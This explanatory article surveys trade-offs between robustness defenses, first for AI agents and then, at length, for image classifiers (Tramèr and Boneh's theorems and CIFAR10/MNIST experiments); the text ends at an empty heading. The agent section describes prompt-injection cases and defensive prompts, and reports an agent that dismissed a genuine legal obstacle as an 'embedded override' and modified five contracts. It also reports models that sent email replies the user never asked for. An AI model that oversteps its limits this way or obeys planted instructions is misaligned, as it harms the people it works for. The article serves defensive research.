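# When robustness to one threat makes AI agents weaker against another

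## Attacks, robustness and AI agents

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when an attacker or a difficult situation pushes it towards a mistake. It is always specific to particular kinds of attack or situation. Hardening an image classifier (a program that assigns pictures to categories) against one kind of doctored picture may leave it no safer against other kinds, or even less safe. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and send messages on a person's behalf.

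Two runs in *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of tests in simulated office software, illustrate this. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a document with an instruction planted among the action items. It recognized the trick and called it a prompt injection, which no other agent explicitly did in 7,224 recorded runs with six models. In the other run, the same model was working on five contracts in the same software, under a prompt that contained safety rules. It found a genuine legal obstacle to changing the contracts and identified it as one. It then classed the obstacle as an "embedded override" under one of the safety rules, dismissed it, and modified all five contracts.

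A sensible precaution against outside instructions could also lead an agent to ignore legitimate rules. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of defenses for agents, includes a prompt that tells the agent to ignore outside attempts to change its task, "including instructions that appear in files, terminal output, or environment data". But workplaces keep many of their real rules in files. In *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one fictional company has a finance procedure that requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is still missing. An agent that followed the *INFUSE* prompt literally would have no reason to wait for the other signature.

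### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested an unprotected classifier on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories. It labeled 95.7% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could shift each color value by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

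A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes the attacker may make. These permitted changes form the perturbation set. Write $r$ for the change that the attacker adds to a picture, with one entry $r_i$ for each color value. An l-infinity ball contains every change with $\max_i |r_i| \le \epsilon$, so the attacker may alter the whole picture but may not move any single value by more than $\epsilon$. The result is faint noise everywhere. An l1 ball contains every change with $\sum_i |r_i| \le \epsilon$. This limits the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels and alter them a lot. Rotations and translations move the picture without changing its colors. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to three pixels.

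These sets of allowed changes overlap surprisingly little. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 color values, and the l1 attacker in the same experiments could change them by a total of 2,000 steps. That is enough to move seven values across the entire scale, which the l-infinity attacker can't do because it is limited to 4 steps per value. But the l-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values by 4 steps each, for a total of 12,288 steps, about six times the l1 attacker's limit.

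Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right whichever change an attacker picks from a given perturbation set. Researchers can't try every change, so they use strong search procedures to look for ones that cause errors. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate that a better attack may lower.

The usual defense is adversarial training. Ordinary training gives a model a labeled example and adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that procedure. For each training picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, a search looks through the perturbation set $S$ for the change that raises the loss $L$ most, and the adjustment then uses the altered picture with the correct label. In symbols, the aim is to find a model $f$ that achieves

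$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{r \in S} L(f(x_i + r),\, y_i).$$

On CIFAR10 this raised robust accuracy against the 4-step noise from zero to 71.0%. But someone has to choose $S$ before training starts, and the formula doesn't reward resistance to changes outside $S$.

### How an agent works and where threats enter

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the output to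 the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, sometimes after hundreds of tool calls.

The prompt thus fills up with text that the user didn't write and may never see. Harnesses label each piece with a role, such as system or user, to indicate how much weight it should carry, but these labels are a weak barrier. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the model receives standing instructions, user requests and tool outputs as one continuous sequence with only markers between them, and that it processes an instruction inside an email with the same machinery as an instruction from its user.

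Prompt injection exploits this. To redirect the agent, the attacker plants an instruction in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the technique to phishing and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight email, where one message gets the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Security researchers also speak of direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing the request. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls the planted kind indirect, and only that kind matters here.

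Attacks can reach an agent through many channels besides web pages and emails. *ARGUS* (2026) lists retrieved documents, tool results, the agent's stored memory, add-on skills, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. It also defines a class of tasks in which the correct next action depends on text from these channels, so the agent can't protect itself by ignoring everything it reads. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workspaces, one tab of a spreadsheet returned a notice that the file was corrupted, with a command to restore it. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the command and continued with the other tabs, even though its prompt allowed it to follow task instructions in files. This was the right decision because the notice was an attack, but a real corruption notice might look much the same.

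Some threats involve no attacker. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents stick to long policy documents, describes runs in which agents followed a message from someone without the necessary authority instead of a standing rule, though nobody in those scenarios meant any harm. Chhabra and colleagues also include unclear requests and the gradual drift of long conversations. For the purpose of comparing defenses, a threat is any specified way that an attacker or circumstances can make a system fail.

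### Persistence and skepticism

Defenses for agents tend to be less exact than a perturbation set. Developers often use training, a prompt or the harness to try to give the agent a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations.

Persistence is the disposition to keep working despite obstacles until a task is complete. It keeps an agent from giving up at the first error message. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instilled it by adding a line to the task telling the agent not to stop "until it's fully done". Whenever the agent tried to stop with the goal unmet, the harness also sent a reminder to keep going, up to six times. Developers also instill persistence by training models on long tasks.

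Skepticism is the disposition not to rely on claims or instructions that the agent cannot verify. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, bases the degree of skepticism on the source. The model may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be more doubtful of a low-quality website, and it should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as commands. When text in a user's message purports to come from Anthropic or from the business that deploys the model, the model can be less wary if the text asks for more caution than if it asks for less. Applying the same rule to files would have helped in the case of the five contracts, but it would also help anyone who forges a warning.

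A skeptical agent often has nothing to check a claim against. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the agent can't verify the approval, a policy of rejecting such claims will block approved refunds as well as fraudulent ones. More skepticism may therefore only make the agent demand more evidence, without making it better at telling genuine text from planted text.

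### Non-transfer, negative transfer and the cost of joint robustness

People often call three different findings a conflict between defenses. Non-transfer means a defense against one threat leaves robustness to another about the same. Negative transfer means the defense makes the system less robust to the other threat. The joint robustness gap is how much worse one model defended against several threats does than separate models each defended against one.

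The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of trials in which an office agent acts correctly when it finds a planted instruction, and when it finds a genuine rule in a file.

| Agent | Resists planted instructions | Obeys genuine rules | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40 | 60 | baseline |
| Prompt A, against planted instructions | 90 | 60 | non-transfer |
| Prompt B, against planted instructions | 90 | 35 | negative transfer |
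| Prompt C, for obeying rules | 40 | 90 | specialist |
| One prompt for both | 80 | 78 | cost of joint robustness: 10 and 12 points |

Readers need the undefended agent's results to interpret the difference between prompts A and B. Both prompts score well below the 90% that prompt C achieves on genuine rules, so without that baseline a reader could conclude that both do damage there, even though prompt A does none. The combined prompt performs worse than the specialist prompt for each threat but better than the undefended agent on both. Lower performance than the specialists when defending against both threats is therefore not evidence of negative transfer.

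Someone who uses prompt A loses nothing but still needs another defense for genuine rules. Prompt B gains 50 points on planted instructions and loses 25 on genuine rules. If the two kinds of failure are equally harmful, prompt B is worth using only where planted instructions turn up more than half as often as genuine rules that stand in the way of a task. An office whose agents meet ten such rules for every planted instruction would be better off without it.

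Papers often report these findings together. Tramèr and Boneh note that defenses tuned to one perturbation type typically offer no guarantee against others, and they cite earlier studies in which such defenses increased vulnerability. They then measure how far one network trained against several attacks falls short of separate networks. They also prove that some pairs of perturbation sets are mutually exclusive in a simple artificial task, meaning that no model does better than chance on average across both. All of this is evidence of conflict, but only the earlier studies concern negative transfer as defined in the table.

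The case of the five contracts looks like negative transfer, since the agent gave its safety rule as the reason for dismissing the legal obstacle, but one run can't establish that. In *Unfinished-Bench*, twelve models worked in simulated organizations where completing the task meant breaking a rule. Without any added push to persist, they broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared in an internal document, against 4.7% when the user stated it directly. No prompt told them to distrust files, so agents apparently discount rules in files even without that instruction. Perhaps the contracts agent would have gone ahead even without its safety rules.

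Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, with SecAlign, a version of it with additional training to resist prompt injection. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to send replies. The original model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. A test of SecAlign alone would have shown that the defense failed to help, but not that the defended model did worse than the original. The reason is less clear, but the rate also rose, from 49.8% to 85.1%, with emails that made no false claim of authority. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to send replies in general, rather than especially susceptible to false claims of permission.

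Even a comparison with an undefended baseline can't reveal harm from a defense if the baseline's robust accuracy is already zero. Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary CIFAR10 network had a robust accuracy of zero against both the l-infinity and the l1 attacks, so the comparison could not have shown negative transfer between them, even if it existed.

### The trade-off with ordinary usefulness

All three findings concern two or more threats. A more familiar trade-off is between robustness and performance when there is no threat. For image classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh recount a result by Tsipras and colleagues, who showed in a simple artificial task that increasing accuracy under l-infinity attack reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

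Training agents and other language-model systems to resist one threat can also leave them more exposed to another. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as translating a document that contained a planted question. The correct output translates the question without answering it. Llama 3.3 70B avoided answering in only 47.8% of cases, but scored 96.5% on fidelity, the share of outputs that did not omit the planted text. With SecAlign training, it avoided answering in 99.3% of cases, but its fidelity fell to 71.0%. Omitting required content makes a translation less useful. If an agent omits a rule about which records it must keep, it is exposed to a different threat.

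Telling an agent to put caution first can make it more vulnerable to fake warnings without reducing its success on ordinary tasks. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave agents this instruction, planted fabricated compliance warnings in text they would read, and measured the share of tasks that an agent completed normally but failed when the fake warning was present. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, this share rose from 9.8% under the original prompt to 86.3% under the cautious one. Its success rate on the same tasks without a warning stayed at 96%, so a test of ordinary usefulness would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got worse on both measures, with failures under fake warnings rising from 27.5% to 41.2% and success without warnings falling from 88% to 71%.

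## Why one classifier may be unable to resist two kinds of attack

A defense against one attack may fail against another because it was poorly trained, in which case more data or a larger network might fix it. But no improvement in training can help in the artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh used to prove that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another. In that task, the attacks turn examples of opposite classes into the same inputs, and a classifier can't give two different answers to one input.

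### Average and worst-case error

A model's adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can make it get wrong, or 100% minus its robust accuracy. For a model $f$, a perturbation set $S$ and an input $x$ with label $y$,

$$R(f; S) = \Pr\left[f(x + r) \ne y \text{ for some } r \in S\right].$$

With several perturbation sets, there are two natural ways to combine the errors:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f; S_i), \qquad R_{\text{max}} = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n).$$

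The average error $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the mean of the error rates under each attack separately. The worst-case error $R_{\text{max}}$ is the error rate when an attacker can choose, for each input, whichever attack works. Union accuracy is 100% minus this worst-case error.

Suppose noise can fool a model on 20 pictures out of 100, and rotation can fool it on 30. The average error across the two attacks is 25%. The worst-case error counts every picture on which at least one attack works. It is 30% if the pictures vulnerable to noise are all vulnerable to rotation too, and 50% if there is no overlap. The worst-case error can never be lower than the average, because an attacker who can choose either attack for each picture does at least as well as one restricted to a single attack. Any lower limit on the average error therefore applies to the worst-case error too.

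Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive if every possible model has an average error of at least one divided by the number of classes. With two classes this is 1/2, the error rate of random guessing. The formula doesn't suit larger numbers of classes, since with ten it gives 10% while random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, but their theorems concern only two classes.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

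The task comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where Tsipras and colleagues used it to study the trade-off with ordinary accuracy. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d + 1$ numbers called features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

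The strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, centered slightly above zero for one class and slightly below for the other. The constant $\alpha$ sets how informative the weak features are as a group.

If $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 3$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, then $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 for class +1 and −300 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100. The sum has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, on the other side of zero. This happens in 0.13% of cases, whereas the strong feature is wrong in 5%.

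Some real data have a similar structure. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from another digit. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely related to the answer, while adversarial training gave weight to only a few strongly related ones.

In the artificial task, the l-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. The l1 attacker may make changes that add up to at most 2. Moving all the weak features by 0.06 is within the l-infinity limit, but it takes a total change of 600, which is 300 times the l1 limit. Turning $x_0$ from +1 into −1 takes a change of 2, which is exactly the l1 limit but 33 times the l-infinity limit, so each kind of feature resists only one of the two attacks.

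### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 states that with these attack sizes, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2.

To prove this, let the l-infinity attacker subtract $2y\eta$ from every weak feature. This moves the center of each bell curve from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Let the l1 attacker replace $x_0$ with $-x_0$, so that the strong feature looks like that of the opposite class. This gives four cases.

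| True label | Attack | Strong feature looks like class | Weak features look like class |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | l-infinity | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l-infinity | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | l1 | −1 | +1 |

The top two rows describe the same distribution of inputs but require opposite answers, and so do the bottom two. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs like those in the top two rows. It is then right with probability $p$ on attacked examples of class +1 and $1 - p$ on those of class −1. Let $q$ be the probability that it answers +1 on inputs like those in the bottom two rows. Both classes are equally common, so

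$$\text{accuracy under l-infinity} = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy under l1} = \frac{(1 - p) + q}{2}.$$

These add up to 1 whatever $p$ and $q$ are, so the two errors also add up to 1, and their average is 1/2. A real attacker may find better changes than these two, so the average error is at least 1/2.

The proof holds however the classifier was built, whether it is a network of any size or a program written by someone who knows the exact formulas above. The bound is also the same for every value of $p_0$, even $p_0 = 1$, where $x_0$ alone would label every unaltered example correctly.

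### A worked example

The table gives error rates for four classifiers with the values chosen above.

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity | l1 | Average of the two attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% | 100% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Best combination for unaltered inputs | 0.05% | 99.5% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 99.5% |
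| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A change of 0.06 can't alter the sign of $x_0$, so a classifier that relies on that sign keeps its ordinary error of 5% under the l-infinity attack. The l1 attacker can raise the error to 100% by reversing $x_0$ only when it is correct. The attack in the proof reverses $x_0$ every time, even when this corrects a mistake, so it achieves an error of only 95%. The average in the table is 52.5% because it assumes the stronger l1 attack, while the attack in the proof would give 50%.

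The l-infinity attack moves the mean of the sum of the weak features from 300 to −300, which raises the error of a classifier that uses this sum to 99.87%. The l1 attack moves the mean only to 298, or 2.98 standard deviations from zero, so the error is 0.14%. Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help either. The best classifier for unaltered inputs takes the sign of $2.94x_0 + 0.06\sum x_i$, which weights each feature by the evidence it provides. It is wrong on only about one in 2,000 unaltered examples but still fails almost completely under the l-infinity attack. If the attacker can choose either attack, a classifier that always answers +1 has a lower error rate than any of the others.

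This example contains all three kinds of conflict between defenses. With the best combination as the undefended model, switching to $x_0$ cuts the l-infinity error from 99.5% to 5% but raises the l1 error from 0.9% to 100%, which is negative transfer. Switching to the weak features improves resistance to l1 and leaves the l-infinity error nearly unchanged, which is close to non-transfer. Two specialists, each tested only on the attack it is built to resist, would have an average error of 2.6%. Any single model has an average error of at least 50%, so requiring one model to resist both attacks adds at least 47 percentage points.

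Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of attacks. An lp attack limits the size of the perturbation $r$, measured as $(\sum_i |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Reversing all the weak features takes a perturbation of size $2\alpha d^{1/p - 1/2}$, which shrinks as $d$ grows if $p$ is above 2 and grows if $p$ is below 2. With a million weak features and $\alpha = 3$, the required size is 0.6 for an l3 attack and 60 for an l1.5 attack. Reversing $x_0$ requires a size of 2 for both.

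### Theorem 2: rotations and translations

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) showed that small rotations and translations alone can make image classifiers much less accurate. To model this attack, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels. They also let $x_0$ vary slightly, following a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $1/\alpha$. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so shuffling them makes no difference. The attacker gains only the ability to move $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N = 7 \times 7 = 49$.

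A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those $N$ positions and using the remaining weak features, but then l-infinity noise defeats it. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ can resist the noise, but the attacker can put some other value where it expects $x_0$. Theorem 2 states that every classifier has an average error across the two attacks of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

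The last term is at most a fixed constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of positions halves this limit on how far below 1/2 the average error can fall.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that moving features around can make $x_0$ appear to have the opposite sign. The attacker first swaps $x_0$ with a random feature among the $N$ positions, where $x_0$ is hard to spot. The attacker then looks for a weak feature that happens to resemble the strong feature of the opposite class and moves it to where $x_0$ was originally. There are usually many such features. For example, with $\alpha = 2$, $d = 200$ and $N = 49$, an example of class +1 has about ten weak features between −1.5 and −0.5 in those positions, and any of them would look normal as the strong feature of class −1.

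The swap leaves a trace, since the other positions now contain one value too many near +1 and one too few near −1. But the number of such values varies by chance from example to example, by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so the trace becomes harder to detect as $N$ grows. Apart from this trace, an example of class +1 after the spatial attack looks like an example of class −1 after the noise attack, so the argument is the same as for Theorem 1.

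For these values, Tramèr and Boneh also estimated the bound numerically from 100,000 simulated samples. One classifier has an error of at most 8% under the noise, and a different one has at most 5% under the spatial attack, but no single classifier can get its average error across the two attacks below about 42.5%. Tramèr and Boneh describe the attacks as nearly mutually exclusive.

### From the artificial task to real images

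Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data, and that such results needn't mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current models rely on superficial statistical patterns that behave like the features in the artificial task. If so, real images may also contain features that resist both attacks, and models could learn to use them.

The result also depends heavily on the attack sizes. If the l-infinity limit in the worked example is cut to a quarter, from 0.06 to 0.015, the attack moves the mean of the weak features' sum from 300 only to 150. A classifier that uses this sum then has an error of 6.7% under the noise and 0.1% under the l1 attack, so the conflict almost disappears. Tramèr and Boneh give a less extreme case, with $\alpha = 2$, an l-infinity limit of $1.5\eta$ and an l1 limit of 3, in which one classifier keeps its worst-case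 error to 35% or less. It uses only the sign of $x_0$, so a large change to that feature has no more effect than reversing its sign. But an attacker who can split the effort between both methods on the same input can set $x_0$ to zero and center every weak feature on zero. The input then carries no information about its label, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

A classifier that resists all the attacks exists in principle if no allowed change can turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image, because every altered picture then has only one correct answer. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this holds for real images under l-infinity noise. On a color scale from 0 to 1, every pair of CIFAR10 training pictures from different classes differed by at least 0.212 in some color value. Attackers in typical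 experiments may change each value by only 0.031, which is too little to make two such pictures identical, even if both are altered. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest example would then be both accurate and robust, at least if future pictures are as well separated as these.

Yang and colleagues didn't test combinations of attacks. A gap of 0.212 is 54 steps on the usual 255-step color scale, and the l1 attacker in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR10 experiments could change 37 color values by that much. Two photographs of different objects normally differ in far more color values than that, so collisions are probably rare, but the l-infinity distances alone don't rule them out.

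A more basic reason to doubt that Theorem 1 applies directly to pictures is that people decide what a picture's correct label is. In the artificial task, an example keeps its label by definition, however much an attacker alters it. If attackers turned a three and a five into exactly the same image, a person would have to give both the same label, so at least one attack would have changed what the picture shows or made it unreadable. People therefore can't reliably recognize the original pictures after both attacks if the attacks are mutually exclusive in the strict sense.

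Researchers sometimes allow changes that are too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a model mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of a set of handwritten digits correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. They made changes within that limit that were meant to make people see a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the pictures altered by an automated method and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee had forced it to keep its original answer even when the digit had changed.

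Another possible solution is to identify the attack before classifying the input. This is impossible in the setting of Theorem 1, where the attacked inputs are identical, but real attacks often leave distinctive marks. Tramèr and Boneh note that rotated CIFAR10 pictures contain black pixels where the rotation leaves empty space, so a program could send those pictures to a classifier trained on rotations and all others to one trained on noise. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a general system of this kind in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*. An attacker has to fool both the part that identifies the attack and the specialized classifier that follows, and Maini, Chen and colleagues argue that changes suited to one of these tasks are less effective at the other.

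Even when a model can resist either of two attacks, the defenses can interfere with each other. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) analyzed noise and color shifts using the gradient, which measures how quickly a model's loss changes as each pixel changes. Resisting small noise requires a short gradient, and resisting color shifts requires a gradient with no component in the color directions. But the model must also remain sensitive enough to whatever distinguishes the classes. Suppose the direction that distinguishes them has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along color and 0.6 at right angles to it. A model that ignores color has to get all its sensitivity from the 0.6 component, so its gradient must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as long as it would be if the model could use color. Small noise, measured by straight-line distance, can then do about two-thirds more damage. Resisting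 color shifts therefore makes the model more vulnerable to noise, but it doesn't rule out resisting both. This analysis holds only for small changes.

A later paper, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), uses the term more loosely. It calls perturbations mutually exclusive when better resistance to one inevitably reduces resistance to the other under fixed training conditions. This describes negative transfer, and two attacks could meet the definition even if a model did much better than chance against both. The measured effects were also asymmetric. The researchers took a CIFAR10 model already trained against l-infinity noise and briefly trained it further on one attack at a time. Further training on lp attacks improved resistance to most of the other kinds, such as simulated fog or blur, while training on most of those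 tended to reduce resistance to lp attacks.

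## What experiments on image classifiers found

Real networks do much better against two attacks at once than any classifier can in the artificial task. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network to resist both l-infinity and l1 changes to CIFAR10 images, and it withstood both on 61.1% of test images. Based on separate networks trained against each attack, the best they could expect was 66.2%. The shortfall comes from making one network resist both attacks. Negative transfer was harder to find, and the best evidence for it comes from later experiments.

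### The 2019 experiments on CIFAR10

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several attacks. Both use every attack to search for a harmful change to each training picture, and the computation this takes grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The average method trains the network on all the altered pictures, while the worst-case method trains it only on the altered version of each picture that has the highest loss.

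They first needed a better l1 attack. The standard search follows the gradient of the loss, but under an l1 limit the steepest step changes only one value in the picture, so the search is very slow. Their attack changes many of the most influential values at once. When they kept the number of changed values fixed during training, the network overfitted to the attack and didn't become robust to l1 changes in general, so they varied the number at random between about 15 and 614 of a picture's 3,072 values.

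The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test pictures. The last column is union accuracy.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against l-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against l1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against both, average method | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Against both, worst-case method | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

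Transfer was positive in both directions, but training against l1 changes helped a lot against l-infinity noise, while the reverse helped only a little. Under l-infinity noise, the l1-trained network was three quarters as accurate as the network trained against that noise.

The best joint network was 5.3 points worse than the specialist against l-infinity noise and 3.7 points worse against l1 changes. With 1,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

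The 66.2% ceiling on union accuracy is optimistic because it assumes that the l1 attack succeeds on every picture where the l-infinity attack does. The joint network came close to this pattern. It withstood the l1 attack on 62.5% of pictures and both attacks on 61.1%, so only 1.4% withstood the l1 attack but not the l-infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

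They also paired l-infinity noise with rotations and translations. This was a better test for negative transfer because the undefended network still classified 5.9% of pictures correctly under rotation, so its accuracy had room to fall. Training against l-infinity noise raised this accuracy to about 9.0%, a figure derived from the trained network's average accuracy of 40.0% across the two attacks. The transfer was again poor, but it was not negative.

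A network trained against both noise and rotation reached a union accuracy of 65.7%, compared with a ceiling of 71.0%. Its average accuracy was 72.4%, or 73.0% when trained with the average method, while the two specialists, each trained against one of the attacks, averaged 76.8%. Sorting the pictures by their black pixels and giving each one to the matching specialist would also average 76.8%. The shortfall in average accuracy therefore comes from the training, not from a limit set by the pictures.

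### Gradient masking on MNIST

Joint training did worst on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers usually consider easy. Tramèr and Boneh added a third kind of change, l2, in which the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures is limited. The specialists reached 91.1% against l-infinity, 78.5% against l1 and 71.8% against l2, but the best joint network had a union accuracy of 52.4%.

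Part of the reason is gradient masking. Most strong attacks use the gradient to decide which pixels to change. If a network's loss is flat around a picture and then jumps suddenly, the gradient doesn't show which changes would fool the network, so the network seems robust even though such a change is within the attacker's reach. To check for this, Tramèr and Boneh also used attacks that ignore the gradient and rely only on the network's predictions. The next table gives accuracy in percent under l2 attacks.

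| Training | Gradient attack | Answers-only attack | Best of all l2 attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| Against l-infinity | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| Against l2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| Against all three, worst-case method | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

L-infinity training gives almost no protection against l2 changes under the answers-only attack, although under the gradient attack it seems to protect even better than l2 training does. The gradient attack should normally be the stronger of the two, as it is against the ordinary network and the l2-trained network. When the answers-only attack does better, as it does against the l-infinity-trained network, the likely cause is masking.

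Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the first layer of the l-infinity network. On a scale from 0 to 1, most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and the l-infinity attacker could change each by at most 0.3. The network had developed filters that respond only to pixels above 0.3, so nothing this attacker does to the black background affects them. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels well past 0.3 and activate the filters. But below that threshold the filters' output doesn't change, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to push.

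The jointly trained networks developed the same filters. They were trained against gradient attacks, so masking lowered their training loss for l1 and l2 without protecting them against l1 and l2 attacks. The networks trained only against l1 or l2 attacks could have lowered their loss in the same way, but they ended up with a higher loss and much better real robustness. The poor union accuracy on MNIST therefore reflects a failure of the training method as well as any conflict between the attacks.

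Under strong enough attacks, the l-infinity network's robustness clearly did not transfer to l1 or l2 changes. Its accuracy was 12.1% under l1 attack, compared with 12.4% for the undefended network, and 11.3% under l2 attack, compared with 8.5%. Tramèr and Boneh mention that some earlier tests of a similar network found it less robust to l1 or l2 changes than an undefended one.

### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

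Union accuracy measures performance against an attacker who chooses one kind of change for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested affine attacks, which split a fixed budget between two kinds, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network trained against both l-infinity noise and rotation fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. The network misclassified, under a mixture, a quarter of the digits it had classified correctly under each attack alone at full strength. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

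Mixing l-infinity and l1 noise did less damage on CIFAR10, where accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. A simple argument explains why. A linear classifier adds up the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Suppose the worst l-infinity noise lowers this total by $A$ and the worst l1 noise lowers it by $B$. If the attacker spends a share $\beta$ of the budget on the first and the rest on the second, the total falls by

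$$\beta A + (1 - \beta) B \le \max(A, B),$$

so mixing never beats the better of the two attacks. Neural networks are far from linear overall but nearly linear close to any one picture, so the same reasoning roughly applies to them.

Rotation is different because an attacker can do much more than half the damage with half the budget. In the artificial task, the spatial attacker swaps the strong feature with a weak one that points the wrong way. The most misleading weak feature is on average about 2.25 standard deviations below its mean when there are 50 positions to choose from, and about 1.97 when there are 25. If the strong feature is 1 and the weak features are centered near zero, the swap shifts the value by 3.25 with 50 positions and 2.97 with 25. Halving the number of positions therefore reduces the damage by only about 9% and leaves half the noise budget free.

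A real attacker can use two attacks at full strength instead of splitting one budget between them. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, searched a grid of permitted rotations and shifts for the one that did the most harm to each picture, then added noise at full strength. A CIFAR10 network trained on the worse of the two separate attacks withstood both on 49.9% of pictures when they were applied separately, but on only 14.3% when they were combined. Another network, trained on noise, rotation and the combination in random alternation, did almost as well against the separate attacks (49.2%) and withstood the combination on 35.3% of pictures. Most of the weakness to combined attacks thus came from leaving them out of training.

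### Where a defense did harm

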